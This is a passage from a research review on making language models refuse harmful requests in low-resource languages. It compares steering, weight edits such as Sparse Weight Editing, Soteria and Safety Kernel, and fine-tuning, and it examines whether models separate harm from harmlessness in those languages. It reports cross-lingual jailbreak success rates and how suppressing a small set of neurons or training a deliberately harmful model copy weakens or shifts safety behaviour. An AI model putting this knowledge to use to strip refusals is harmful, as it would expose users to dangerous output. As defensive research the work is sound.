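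To keep replies in the user's language, Zhao and colleagues remove up to 40% of the language component in the middle layers and add some back in the upper layers, which determine the words the model writes. The share of replies in the user's language then mostly held steady, and for Qwen-2.5-7B in mathematics it rose from 79.8% to 84.4%.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, also found that the language of the reply depends mainly on the last layers. When Qwen 3.5-2B replied to Chinese prompts, 89% of the characters were Chinese. Removing one language direction from the early or middle layers had no effect on the replies, but removing it at the final layer cut that share to 17.6%, and the rest was mostly English. A defence confined to the middle layers could therefore leave the reply in the user's language, if the language component interferes with refusal in those layers.

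### Learning a map from parallel sentences

The alternative is to learn what an activation would have been in English. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, call their version INCLINE. (This is a different team from the one that built PolyRefuse.) For each language they took 500 sentences with English translations, mostly from news commentary, and recorded the last-token activation of each sentence at every layer. They then found the matrix W that minimises

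Σ |W·h(sentence) − h(its English translation)|²

over the 500 pairs. This is ordinary least squares, with a formula for the answer, and for Swahili it took 172 seconds on one graphics card.

Removing the language component only deletes part of an activation, but a map can also stretch and rotate it. This could matter for safety. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that the difference between harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. Removal would not strengthen this weaker signal, but a map could multiply it by about 1.5 to 1.7 to match English. However, least squares can learn the right stretch only from sentences that differ in harmfulness, and news commentary contains few harmful requests.

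INCLINE doesn't replace the activation with its English estimate. It adds a multiple of the estimate to the last token of the prompt at each layer,

h′ = h + α·W·h,

with α between −1 and 1, chosen separately for each language and task. In the example above, a good map would carry the harmful Swahili request (6, 5) to its English counterpart (6, 1). With α = 0.5, the result is (6, 5) + (3, 0.5) = (9, 5.5). The second entry has grown, but it has shrunk relative to the first, from 83% of it to 61%. Models rescale activations before each layer reads them, so the proportions are what count.

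Wang, Wu and colleagues tested INCLINE on nine sets of tasks in 21 languages, mainly with BLOOMZ-7B, an older multilingual model. The tasks included commonsense inference, factual recall, translation and mathematics. The largest average gain was on a test where the model chooses the correct ending to a short story from two options. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 79.9% overall, and in Swahili from 50.5%, about the level expected from guessing, to 59.7%. On the other tasks scored by accuracy, the average gains ranged from 1.1 to 3.6 points. Answering took about 12% longer with INCLINE.

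Translating the question with Google Translate scored higher than INCLINE on five of the seven tasks on which Wang, Wu and colleagues compared them. The difference was largest in factual recall, where translation scored 73.6% and INCLINE 43.2%. The models tested were old, and INCLINE did better on the story endings task. Still, an operator who already translates requests for a safety check would have little reason to approximate the translation inside the model.

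Two of the results also cast doubt on the explanation that INCLINE moves activations toward English. For Chinese, the best α was negative, so the model did better when INCLINE moved its activations away from their English estimates. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the sign depends on how closely a language is related to English. That would be a problem for a defence meant for languages such as Khmer or Yoruba, which are unrelated to English. Some of the largest gains also started from scores far below chance. Mistral-7B went from 2.6% to 25.7% on the Swahili story endings, where random guessing would score 50%. INCLINE must have helped it answer in the expected format, which is useful but different from transferring an English ability.

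### No direct test on harmful requests

The improvements reported so far in this section are all in reasoning, knowledge or translation. No published study appears to remove the language component from a model's activations, or map them onto English, and then count how many harmful requests the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues name planning and reflection as abilities to try next, but don't mention refusal.

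Two studies come close. Liang and colleagues use the kind of training data that INCLINE lacks, fitting a map from the activations of harmful requests in low-resource languages to the patterns that accompany safe behaviour in English. But they build the map into the model's weights. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) trains a jailbreak detector on representations meant to be insensitive to language. This detector resembles the gate, since it classifies the request without changing how the model processes it.

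The gains in reasoning are only weak evidence that refusals would improve. A mathematics problem has the same answer in every language, so a model that works on it in a form closer to English should do better. To refuse a request, the model must also act on what it has recognised, and that step may happen elsewhere in the network.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* gives a specific reason to doubt that removing the language component would help. In the model tested, harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart at layer 9. The activation change that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the difference between them (the harm direction) at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. When the experimenters added the harm direction at layer 10, the effect disappeared before the output. By layer 11, much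 of the language component had already disappeared without intervention, yet the model still refused unevenly across languages. Removing the rest of it there would probably change little.

That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network, and the finding may not hold for other designs. Aziz and colleagues got the largest drop in refusals by projecting out the harmfulness direction at layer 15 of 28 in Qwen, 20 of 42 in Gemma and 10 of 32 in Llama. The middle layers do affect refusal in those models, and Zhao and colleagues could also remove the language component from the middle layers without much damage to the replies.

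### Whether language and safety overlap

Researchers still disagree about whether language and safety occupy separate parts of the activation. Srivastav argues that they do. He took 20,000 pairs of sentences in two languages from United Nations documents, used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the data varied most, and picked the one that best separated the two languages. Moving activations along this "language axis" changed the language of the reply. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, it raised the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts from 0% to 99.4%, whereas a push of the same size in a random direction produced 2.7%.

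The evidence on safety is a single prompt given to Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. It refused in Spanish, and after Srivastav pushed the activations toward English at layer 5, it refused in English. He concludes that language and safety behaviour are orthogonal, and that safety training in English should carry over to other languages.

The example doesn't support this. Srivastav calls the prompt a harmful query, but it is a sentence from a news story about mice that are no longer diabetic. The Spanish refusal was a mistake, and in the English one the model declined to discuss child abuse, which the prompt had not mentioned. Srivastav also lists two replies after pushes at layer 9, and neither was a refusal. One asked, in a mixture of Spanish and English, for more context about the mice, and the other asked in English about a politician's statement. So the model still refused in only one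 of three attempts. If anything, the example suggests that moving an activation along the language axis can change whether the model refuses.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, examined the premise much more thoroughly. They applied sparse autoencoders, the tool from which Faruna took a single harm feature, to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave the models several thousand potentially harmful questions about technology in eight languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Russian and Vietnamese), and a majority vote of three other models labelled each answer harmful or harmless. For each language and layer, they then picked out

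- five *harm features*, whose activity best predicted a harmful answer;
- five *harmless features*, whose activity best predicted a refusal or another safe answer;
- five *language features*, whose activity best predicted that the prompt was in that language.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured overlap by taking each safety feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the five language features and averaging the results. In the last third of the layers, where the safety features were most predictive, the overlap for harm features averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but was only about 0.1 in Gemma. It was highest for Hindi in Qwen, at 0.57. English had the least overlap of any language in Qwen.

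They then tested whether the overlap has consequences, by deleting the five harm features while the models answered Hindi requests.

| Hindi requests, harm features deleted | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with language features at that layer | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Harmful answers before (%) | 27.2 | 50.9 | 10.9 |
| Harmful answers after (%) | 8.2 | 19.6 | 7.5 |
| Fully fluent answers after (%) | 76.1 | 79.3 | 95.4 |

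Harmful answers became less common in all three models. The share of text in Hindi also fell substantially in Llama and Qwen, while Gemma's output stayed in Hindi. The judges counted incoherent answers as safe, so some of the apparent improvement in Llama and Qwen may come from incoherence.

In a second experiment on Qwen, with Vietnamese requests, Upadhyaya and Sikdar deleted the harmless features for Vietnamese and replaced its harm features with those for Chinese. When the features overlapped strongly with language features (about 0.46), the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 points, and harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 15.6%. With features chosen for minimal overlap (about 0.03), the share of Vietnamese fell by about one point, and harmful answers fell to 17.2%. This is the clearest evidence that editing safety features damages the output language only when they overlap with language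 features, and that some of the safety effect is available with minimal overlap.

These experiments change safety features and measure the damage to language. The defence does the reverse, but the geometry applies in both directions. If a safety direction and a language direction have a cosine similarity of c, removing a fraction λ of the language direction leaves

1 − λc²

of the safety signal. For Hindi in Qwen, with c = 0.57, complete removal would delete about a third of the signal, and removal at Zhao and colleagues' maximum strength of 0.4 would delete 13%. With the averages for Qwen and Llama, complete removal would delete 12% and 9%, and in Gemma about 1%.

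These losses are modest, but the estimate is rough. The losses could be larger because a language subspace has several directions, which together can overlap with a safety feature more than any one of them does. They could also be smaller, because the figures come from the late layers, and in Llama and Qwen the overlap was lower in the middle layers, where an operator would remove the component. None of the eight languages is among those that Aziz and colleagues class as low-resource, so the overlap in Amharic or Khmer could be quite different. These figures suggest that the losses would be smallest in Gemma, which is also the model that needs the defence least.

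Losing part of the safety signal could also help, depending on which part is lost. The harm features predict that the model will give a harmful answer, and deleting them made such answers rarer. Removing the language component might have the same effect if it overlaps mainly with the harm features, but it would weaken refusals if it overlaps mainly with the harmless features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar are inconsistent about which features are more tied to language. Their layer-by-layer results for Llama show the harm features becoming more tied to language in the late layers and the harmless features becoming less so, but in their discussion they write that the harmless features are more tied to language in both Llama and Qwen.

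An operator could avoid part of the problem by subtracting a fixed vector (the average Swahili activation minus the average English one) instead of projecting out the language direction. A hypothetical example uses the same averages, refusal direction and threshold of 2.5 as before, but harm and language overlap, so that harmful Swahili requests average (5, 4) and harmless ones average (3, 6).

| Swahili requests | Harmful score | Harmless score | Gap |
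|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6 | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| Language direction projected out | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| (0, 4) subtracted from each | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Projecting out the language direction and subtracting the same vector from every Swahili request both get the harmful request refused. Projection also erases the part of the harm signal that lies along the language direction, whereas subtraction leaves the gap between harmful and harmless requests intact. Subtraction is close to Srivastav's pushes along the language axis, which changed the language of the reply, so it would need the same care in the upper layers as projection does. It also can't help with a language in which the gap was too small to begin with.

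## Editing a small set of weights once instead of steering every request

A developer can also change the model's weights once and then serve the model as usual. The edited model has the same size and speed as the original, runs on the same software, and needs no translator or classifier when a request arrives. Anyone who downloads the edited weights gets the protection, whereas steering protects users only if the operator sets it up.

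### Sparse Weight Editing

Liang and colleagues presented Sparse Weight Editing at ICML 2026. It edits the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately. Each feed-forward neuron's value depends on a single column of a weight matrix, so a developer can change one neuron without changing the rest of the matrix.

To find the neurons that matter for safety, they ran harmful and harmless questions in eight languages through each model and compared every neuron's average activation on the two sets. They kept a neuron if this difference was more than two standard deviations above the average for its layer, or if it exceeded one standard deviation of the neuron's own values. (Their main text asks for both conditions, but their appendix accepts either.)

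High-resource languages shared many of these neurons with English and with each other, and low-resource languages shared fewer. Liang and colleagues think this is why amplifying the English safety neurons helps some languages much more than others. The edit instead changes the neurons' weights so that a harmful Bengali request, for example, activates them the way its English version does.

Let X hold the inputs that harmful low-resource requests bring to the layer, W the current weights of the safety neurons, and Y the values those neurons take on the English versions. The shortfall is D = Y − XW. The edit ΔW is the change in weights that minimises

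‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖X₀ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²,

where X₀ holds the inputs from harmless requests. Minimising ‖XΔW − D‖² closes the shortfall. The γ term penalises any change in how the neurons respond to harmless requests, and the λ term keeps the edit small. Because every term is a square, the minimum has an exact formula, much as in ordinary least squares:

ΔW = (XᵀX + γX₀ᵀX₀ + λI)⁻¹XᵀD.

Computing ΔW takes one pass, without the repeated small adjustments of gradient training. Liang and colleagues then use singular value decomposition to reduce ΔW to its few strongest patterns, so that it doesn't fit quirks of a small set of examples. The number of patterns kept made little difference for Llama-3.2-1B, whose share of unsafe answers stayed between 14.9% and 17.5% with anything from 4 to 512.

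How well an edit can protect harmless requests depends on how much their inputs to the layer differ from those of harmful requests. Suppose the layer's input has two entries and a safety neuron has to rise by 3 on a harmful Bengali request with input (2, 1). If a harmless Bengali request has input (2, 0), adding (0, 3) to the neuron's weights raises the neuron by 3 on the harmful request and by 0 on the harmless one. If the harmless input is (2, 0.5), the same result requires a change of (−1.5, 6), which is about twice as large. The λ term limits such large changes, so part of the shortfall would remain. If the two inputs were identical, no edit could raise the neuron for one and not the other.

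Liang and colleagues tested the edit on seven small models with 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, an English collection that they machine-translated into seven other languages. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged the answers.

| Unsafe answers before → after the edit (%) | English | Chinese | Japanese | Thai | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 → 0 | 19 → 9 | 48 → 26 | 22 → 10 | 57 → 46 | 35 → 37 |
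| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 25 → 11 | 7 → 1 | 35 → 21 | 12 → 15 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 72 → 56 | 63 → 39 | 62 → 46 | 52 → 44 | 66 → 55 | 48 → 43 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 21 → 6 | 19 → 4 | 60 → 48 | 27 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19 → 5 | 10 → 2 | 18 → 4 | 22 → 6 | 58 → 49 | 38 → 26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19 → 4 | 20 → 1 | 26 → 5 | 18 → 5 | 50 → 36 | 32 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 12 → 3 | 9 → 4 | 31 → 19 | 15 → 8 |

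In all seven models, unsafe answers also became rarer in Vietnamese and Indonesian, but the proportional reduction was smallest in Bengali or Hebrew. Even the best model gave unsafe answers to 19% of the Bengali questions. Both Llama models got slightly worse in Hebrew, by six or seven answers out of 313, which may be chance. The Bengali results don't support Liang and colleagues' claim that the gains are particularly large in low-resource languages, and Bengali is the most plausible example of such a language in their test. The test includes none of the six languages that Aziz and colleagues class as low-resource.

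Scores on multilingual tests of mathematics and general knowledge changed by less than one point in four of the models. Each of the other three lost between 2.3 and 2.5 points on one of the tests. Keeping the losses this small depended on the two components that protect harmless behaviour, which Liang and colleagues call UtilityAnchor and Regular. Without Regular, Llama-3.2-1B's mathematics score fell from 18.6% to 0.1%, and its unsafe answers rose from 28% to 69%. Without UtilityAnchor, the mathematics score fell to 11.0%.

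### Soteria

*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) edits attention weights instead. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from other tokens, and an output matrix, which writes the results into the residual stream. This matrix has one block of weights per head. Soteria changes only the blocks for heads that matter in a given language.

To find those heads, Banerjee and colleagues translated five simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, into each language. They showed the model prompts with several worked examples and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which misleads the model, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the more important they considered the head.

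Their abstract describes the selected heads as those most responsible for harmful content. But none of the five tasks involves harm, so the selection can only show which heads help the model do tasks in that language. The information about harm comes from a second model. Banerjee and colleagues trained a copy of the original on harmful questions with harmful answers, and took the difference between the two sets of weights. In the selected blocks, they then moved the original the opposite way:

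new weights = original − λ × (harmful copy − original).

Soteria needs some training, and a developer has to build a deliberately harmful model to use it. Liang and colleagues call that step risky when they criticise RESTA, an earlier method that also relies on such a model.

An 8-billion-parameter model has about 1,024 heads. Editing half of them changes 512 × 128 × 4,096 weights, or about 3% of the model. The basic method makes a different edit for each language, so a developer would have to serve a dozen versions of the model. A variant called SoteriaU avoids this by selecting heads that rank highly in at least three quarters of the 12 languages studied and making one edit for all 12 languages. The table shows its results on MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge. Banerjee and colleagues class Bengali, Tamil and Telugu as low-resource, following Deng and colleagues.

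| Unsafe answers before → after SoteriaU (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43 → 26 | 35 → 25 | 35 → 12 | 21 → 4 |
| Chinese | 51 → 20 | 23 → 10 | 37 → 8 | 22 → 4 |
| Thai | 49 → 34 | 26 → 8 | 33 → 28 | 21 → 20 |
| Bengali | 34 → 32 | 14 → 11 | 20 → 2 | 16 → 15 |
| Tamil | 52 → 22 | 47 → 34 | 10 → 4 | 26 → 22 |
| Telugu | 30 → 16 | 30 → 28 | 5 → 2 | 23 → 21 |

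One edit reduced unsafe answers in nearly every language, but by very different amounts. Phi improved greatly in English and Chinese but hardly at all in Bengali or Telugu. On XThreatBench, a set of harmful requests that Banerjee and colleagues based on Meta's content rules, Phi became less safe in five of the 12 languages. In Thai, the share of unsafe answers rose from 5% to 16%.

The choice of heads seems to matter. Banerjee and colleagues also tried subtracting the largest 3% of the harmful copy's weight changes, regardless of where they were in the model. In high-resource languages, 30–35% of Llama's answers were still unsafe after this edit, compared with 15–20% after Soteria. Scores on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by at most 0.1 points. Both tests are in English, so they don't measure whether the edit damaged the model's Tamil.

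The text describing these results doesn't always match the tables. According to the text, the rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages is often above 60% before the edit and rarely below 40% after it. In the MultiJail table, the highest rate in those languages before the edit is 52%, and no rate after the edit exceeds 34%.

### Neurons shared by six languages

A single edit for all languages would be easier to justify if the languages relied on the same neurons. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons shared across English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. For each language, they ranked feed-forward neurons by how much more strongly and consistently each one responded to harmful requests than to harmless ones, and kept the top 5,000. The neurons on all six lists, the "safety kernel", make up 0.12% of the neurons examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15%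 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Suppressing the kernel raised the average share of unsafe answers on MultiJail from 16% to 69% in Qwen and from 27% to 72% in Llama. Suppressing the same number of random neurons changed the share by at most 2.3 points. Refusals in these languages evidently depend on a small common set of neurons. This is compatible with the weak overlap that Liang and colleagues found, because the kernel is only about a quarter of each language's own list of neurons. Bengali fits the common pattern least well, since leaving it out of the comparison enlarged the kernel by 17.6%, more than leaving out any other language.

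Xie and colleagues also tested whether the neurons' activations could transfer between languages. They averaged the kernel's activations while the model wrote refusals in English and Chinese, then added four times that average while the model handled harmful requests in other languages. Unsafe answers fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma-2-9B.

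As tested, this is unconditional steering. Because it adds the same numbers at every token of every request, a developer could get the same effect by permanently storing them in the model as constant terms. Xie and colleagues don't report how the model responded to harmless requests.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning the same kind of neurons works much better than these edits, but it requires training data and computing time. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the Safety Kernel study, identified safety neurons in attention as those whose removal strongly affected the model's output on jailbreak requests but not on ordinary ones. Each language shared some of these neurons with English. The team then trained only the English safety neurons, 0.51–0.57% of the model's parameters, on 802 harmful English requests paired with refusals and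 on translations of these into other languages.

On MultiJail in English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali, unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 29.4% to 3.4%. In Bengali alone, they fell from 65.7% to 6.0%. When Zhang and colleagues left Bengali out of the training data, the rate still fell to 12.8%. (Their table labels this result AdvBench-x, another benchmark, but the starting rate matches the one they report for MultiJail elsewhere.) Much of the benefit comes from training itself. Across seven languages, training random neurons reduced unsafe answers from 31.5% to 13.1%, and training the same number of safety neurons reduced them to 2.2%.

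The Safety Kernel study offers the fairest comparison between training and not training because it tried both on the same neurons, with the same benchmark and judge. Besides transferring activations, Xie and colleagues applied LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, to the kernel alone. In Llama, LoRA cut unsafe answers by 80%, from 26.5% to 5.3%, while transferring activations cut them by 15%. In Qwen, LoRA cut them by 54% and transfer by 41%. The transfer figures leave out the two source languages, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in Llama is too large for that to explain.

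Liang and colleagues compared their edit with *MPO*, by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, on the same questions. *MPO* trains a model to prefer safe answers in other languages as strongly as it does in English. The table gives the share of unsafe answers across all eight languages.

| Unsafe answers (%) | Original | Edit | MPO | MPO, then edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
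| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 60.9 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 21.4 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The edit did better than MPO on both Llama models and worse on all five Qwen models. Combining the edit with MPO gave the fewest unsafe answers every time, so a developer who has already trained a model for multilingual safety may still gain from an edit.

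Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. Soteria and the fine-tuning of shared neurons were both tested on MultiJail with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o as the judge, but the results for the unmodified model differ widely. Banerjee and colleagues found that it answered 43% of English requests and 34% of Bengali ones unsafely, while Zhang and colleagues found 10% and 66%. Part of the gap may arise because Banerjee and colleagues asked the judge whether a text raised ethical concerns, while Zhang and colleagues asked whether it fulfilled the malicious request. Even the order of the two languages is reversed, so subtracting one paper's results from the other's is not a sound way to compare the methods.

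The two studies with shared authors don't fully agree either. *Safety Kernel* lists 4.4% unsafe answers for Zhang and colleagues' method on Llama, but their own paper reports 3.4%. LoRA on the kernel scored 4.35%, so which of the two trained methods did better depends on which figure is used. *Who Transfers Safety?* also gives ordinary LoRA identical results on Gemma and Llama (33.06% on MultiJail and 2.66% on AdvBench-x), which looks like a copying error.

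### Permanence and side effects

An operator can switch steering off, or let a gate apply it only to suspicious requests, but a weight edit applies to every request. Liang and colleagues built their edit for languages other than English, yet it also cut Qwen2.5-3B's rate of unsafe answers in English from 19% to 4%. Any unwanted effects of the edit could reach English speakers too.

The closest thing to an answer is the penalty on changing how the model handles harmless requests. If the penalty works, the edit has almost no effect on those requests and doesn't need to be switched off. Liang and colleagues call this a null-space constraint, which normally means no change at all, but their formula only penalizes changes, and only for requests that resemble the harmless examples. A developer could also keep the edit as a separate add-on and apply it only to selected requests, which is practical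 because the edit is small. But something would then have to select the requests, which removes the main advantage over steering.

The evidence on other skills is more reassuring, and it suggests that changing fewer weights preserves them better. Zhang and colleagues found that training all of Gemma's weights on their safety data reduced its MMLU score from 79.0% to 12.9%, while training only the safety neurons left it at 79.4%. In Xie and colleagues' test, ordinary LoRA lowered Llama's mathematics score from 47.0% to 38.1%, while LoRA on the kernel lowered it only to 46.1%.

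However, none of the four studies reports how many harmless requests the changed models refuse in any language. Zhang and colleagues give only a few examples, such as a model that still provides a recipe for a "chocolate bomb" dessert. A model could keep its exam scores and still start refusing Bengali questions about medicines or household chemicals. Zhang and colleagues also warn that anchoring safety to English neurons may impose English speakers' norms about harm on other cultures.

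## Whether models recognise harm in low-resource languages

Steering works only if the model's activations already differ between harmful and harmless requests. If both kinds of request produced the same activations in Khmer, a gate could not separate them, and adding the refusal direction would make the model refuse both. Removing the language component or editing the weights would also fail, because both methods depend on the same difference. Only translation would still help, because the guard processes English text.

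Researchers disagree about how well models recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages, and part of the dispute is about measurement. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, presented at ICML 2026, attributes unsafe answers in these languages to harmful requests lying too close to harmless ones in the model's activations. Attacks succeeded more often as the separation fell further below its level in English. Wang and colleagues and Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, also attribute unsafe answers to weaker separation. Aziz and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless requests remain separable in most low-resource languages, but that the model fails to act on the difference.

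### Silhouette scores and AUC

Wang and colleagues, like Verma and Bharadwaj, compare languages by the silhouette score, which measures how compact and distinct two groups of points are. For a given request, let a be its average distance from the other requests in its own group, and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and a language's score is the average over all requests. Two tight, distant clusters score close to 1, and two thoroughly mixed ones score about 0. Distance adds up the differences in every dimension of the activation. The AUC that Aziz and colleagues report uses only each request's score along a single direction.

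The silhouette score and the AUC can suggest very different degrees of separation in the same data. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the harmful and harmless averages differ by 2 in one dimension and are identical in the other 99. Two requests from the same group are then about √200 ≈ 14.14 apart, because each dimension contributes 2 to the squared distance. Two requests from different groups are about √204 ≈ 14.28 apart. The silhouette score is 0.14/14.28, or about 0.01, which suggests complete overlap, even though the AUC along the one dimension that differs is 0.92.

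| Dimensions | AUC along the useful one | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

A low silhouette score therefore doesn't show that the signal is missing. A model's layers take dot products with the activation, so a later layer can use the one useful direction and ignore the other 99.

The silhouette score can also overstate how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests. Wang and colleagues found the highest scores in English, as they expected, but Yoruba scored moderately and sometimes beat German, although the models answered harmful requests far more often in Yoruba. They explain that the harmful Yoruba activations sit close together. This reduces the average distance within the group (*a*), which raises the silhouette score even when the two groups are poorly separated.

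The correlation with attack success is harder to dismiss, but it fits both views. The uneven drop in scores that Aziz and colleagues found would also narrow the gap, while leaving most of the signal intact. Retraining results don't settle the question either. The method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* widens the gap and brings attack success in low-resource languages close to zero. *LASA* (2026) starts from nearly the opposite premise, that models already have a language-independent representation of meaning and developers should attach safety training to it. It also reduces attack success, from an average of 24.7% to 2.8% on Llama-3.1-8B.

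### Toxic sentences in English, Hindi, German and Chinese

Verma and Bharadwaj tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each language, they ran 2,500 toxic and 2,500 harmless sentences through a model, took the final-layer activations and reduced them to ten numbers with principal component analysis. They did this before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The table gives the silhouette scores after alignment.

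| Silhouette | English | Hindi | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

English has the highest score in every model, and alignment increased it far more than the scores for other languages. In Llama-2, for example, the English score rose from 0.01 to 0.54 and the Chinese score from 0.00 to 0.09. This is good evidence that alignment reshapes activations mainly in English.

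The silhouette scores are poor evidence about why models answer harmful requests. If low scores led to unsafe answers, models should answer harmful requests most often in Chinese, which has the lowest score of the four languages in all seven models. But in Wang and colleagues' test, Gemma-2-9B answered only 3.1% of harmful Chinese requests. The scores also come from abusive sentences, which, unlike harmful requests, don't ask the model to do anything.

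Some of the differences probably come from the sentences themselves. Before alignment, toxic and harmless sentences were more distinct in Hindi than in English in four of the five base models, so safety training can't be the reason. Using principal component analysis to reduce activations to ten numbers avoids the worst of the dimension problem, but it keeps the directions along which the data vary most and could drop a harm direction with little variance.

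Verma and Bharadwaj's strongest evidence comes from a test that controls for topic. They paired toxic sentences with harmless versions that often differed by only one or two tokens, so a difference in topic could not explain a separation between them. In Llama-2, the toxic and harmless sentences still separated in a two-dimensional plot when they were in English, but not when they were in Hindi. The Hindi sentences could still differ in a dimension that the plot does not show.

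None of this evidence covers a low-resource language. Verma and Bharadwaj describe Hindi, German and Chinese as medium-resource, though German and Chinese are high-resource by the Common Crawl criterion.

### Literal and localised requests in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil et al., 2026) studies Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers used Google Translate to translate Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline, and had native speakers correct the results. Native speakers on the team then rewrote the requests with local idioms and settings while keeping the harmful intent. For Twi, the team also adapted a small set of prompts that community members had written in English.

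Oppong and colleagues computed a refusal direction r for each language by the usual recipe and compared it with the English one. Their main measure is the retained component,

retained = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%.

The table shows the gap between harmful and safe requests along the English refusal direction at layer 16, as a percentage of the gap in English, for literal and localised requests. A negative value means that harmful requests score lower than safe ones. Lowering all scores by the same amount would not change the percentage.

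| Retained component (%), literal / localised | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Less than 10% of the English gap remains in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model. Localising the requests changed the value by at most 3.2 points, so almost all of the loss comes with the language and very little with the cultural setting. More of the gap remains in the other combination, Swahili in Llama, and native speakers also found that Llama refused harmful requests somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

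These results conflict with Aziz and colleagues' AUCs. Both studies tested Qwen2.5 in Swahili and Amharic at neighbouring layers (15 and 16), but harmful and harmless requests are well separated in Aziz and colleagues' data and level in these results. A difference between measures can't explain the conflict here, because both studies look at separation along one direction. If the two groups were 2 standard deviations apart in English, retaining 10% of that separation in another language would leave 0.2, for an AUC of only 0.56. To reach 0.85, which most languages exceed in Aziz and colleagues' data, the English groups would have to be nearly 15 standard deviations apart, unless activations vary much less in the other language.

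The most likely explanations are differences in the requests and in how each study computed the direction. Aziz and colleagues computed theirs from ten high-resource languages pooled together, which may have averaged out features specific to English. Their harmless requests are everyday instructions, which could be easier to tell from harmful ones than the safe prompts in the African study. The length of the English direction also differs between the four comparisons in the African study, so it can't have been computed from the same English requests each time.

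Oppong and colleagues' figures also show that the harmful and safe groups don't coincide. The retained component is the cosine similarity of the two directions multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. Dividing it by the cosine shows that the harmful and safe averages are 28% to 60% as far apart in these languages as in English. For Swahili in Qwen, they are 49% as far apart, with almost none of that distance along the English direction. Sampling noise and topic must account for some of the distance, but the models may also represent harm in these languages along a direction that English safety training doesn't use. That would be consistent with Ivanova's result for Bashkir, whose harmfulness direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one.

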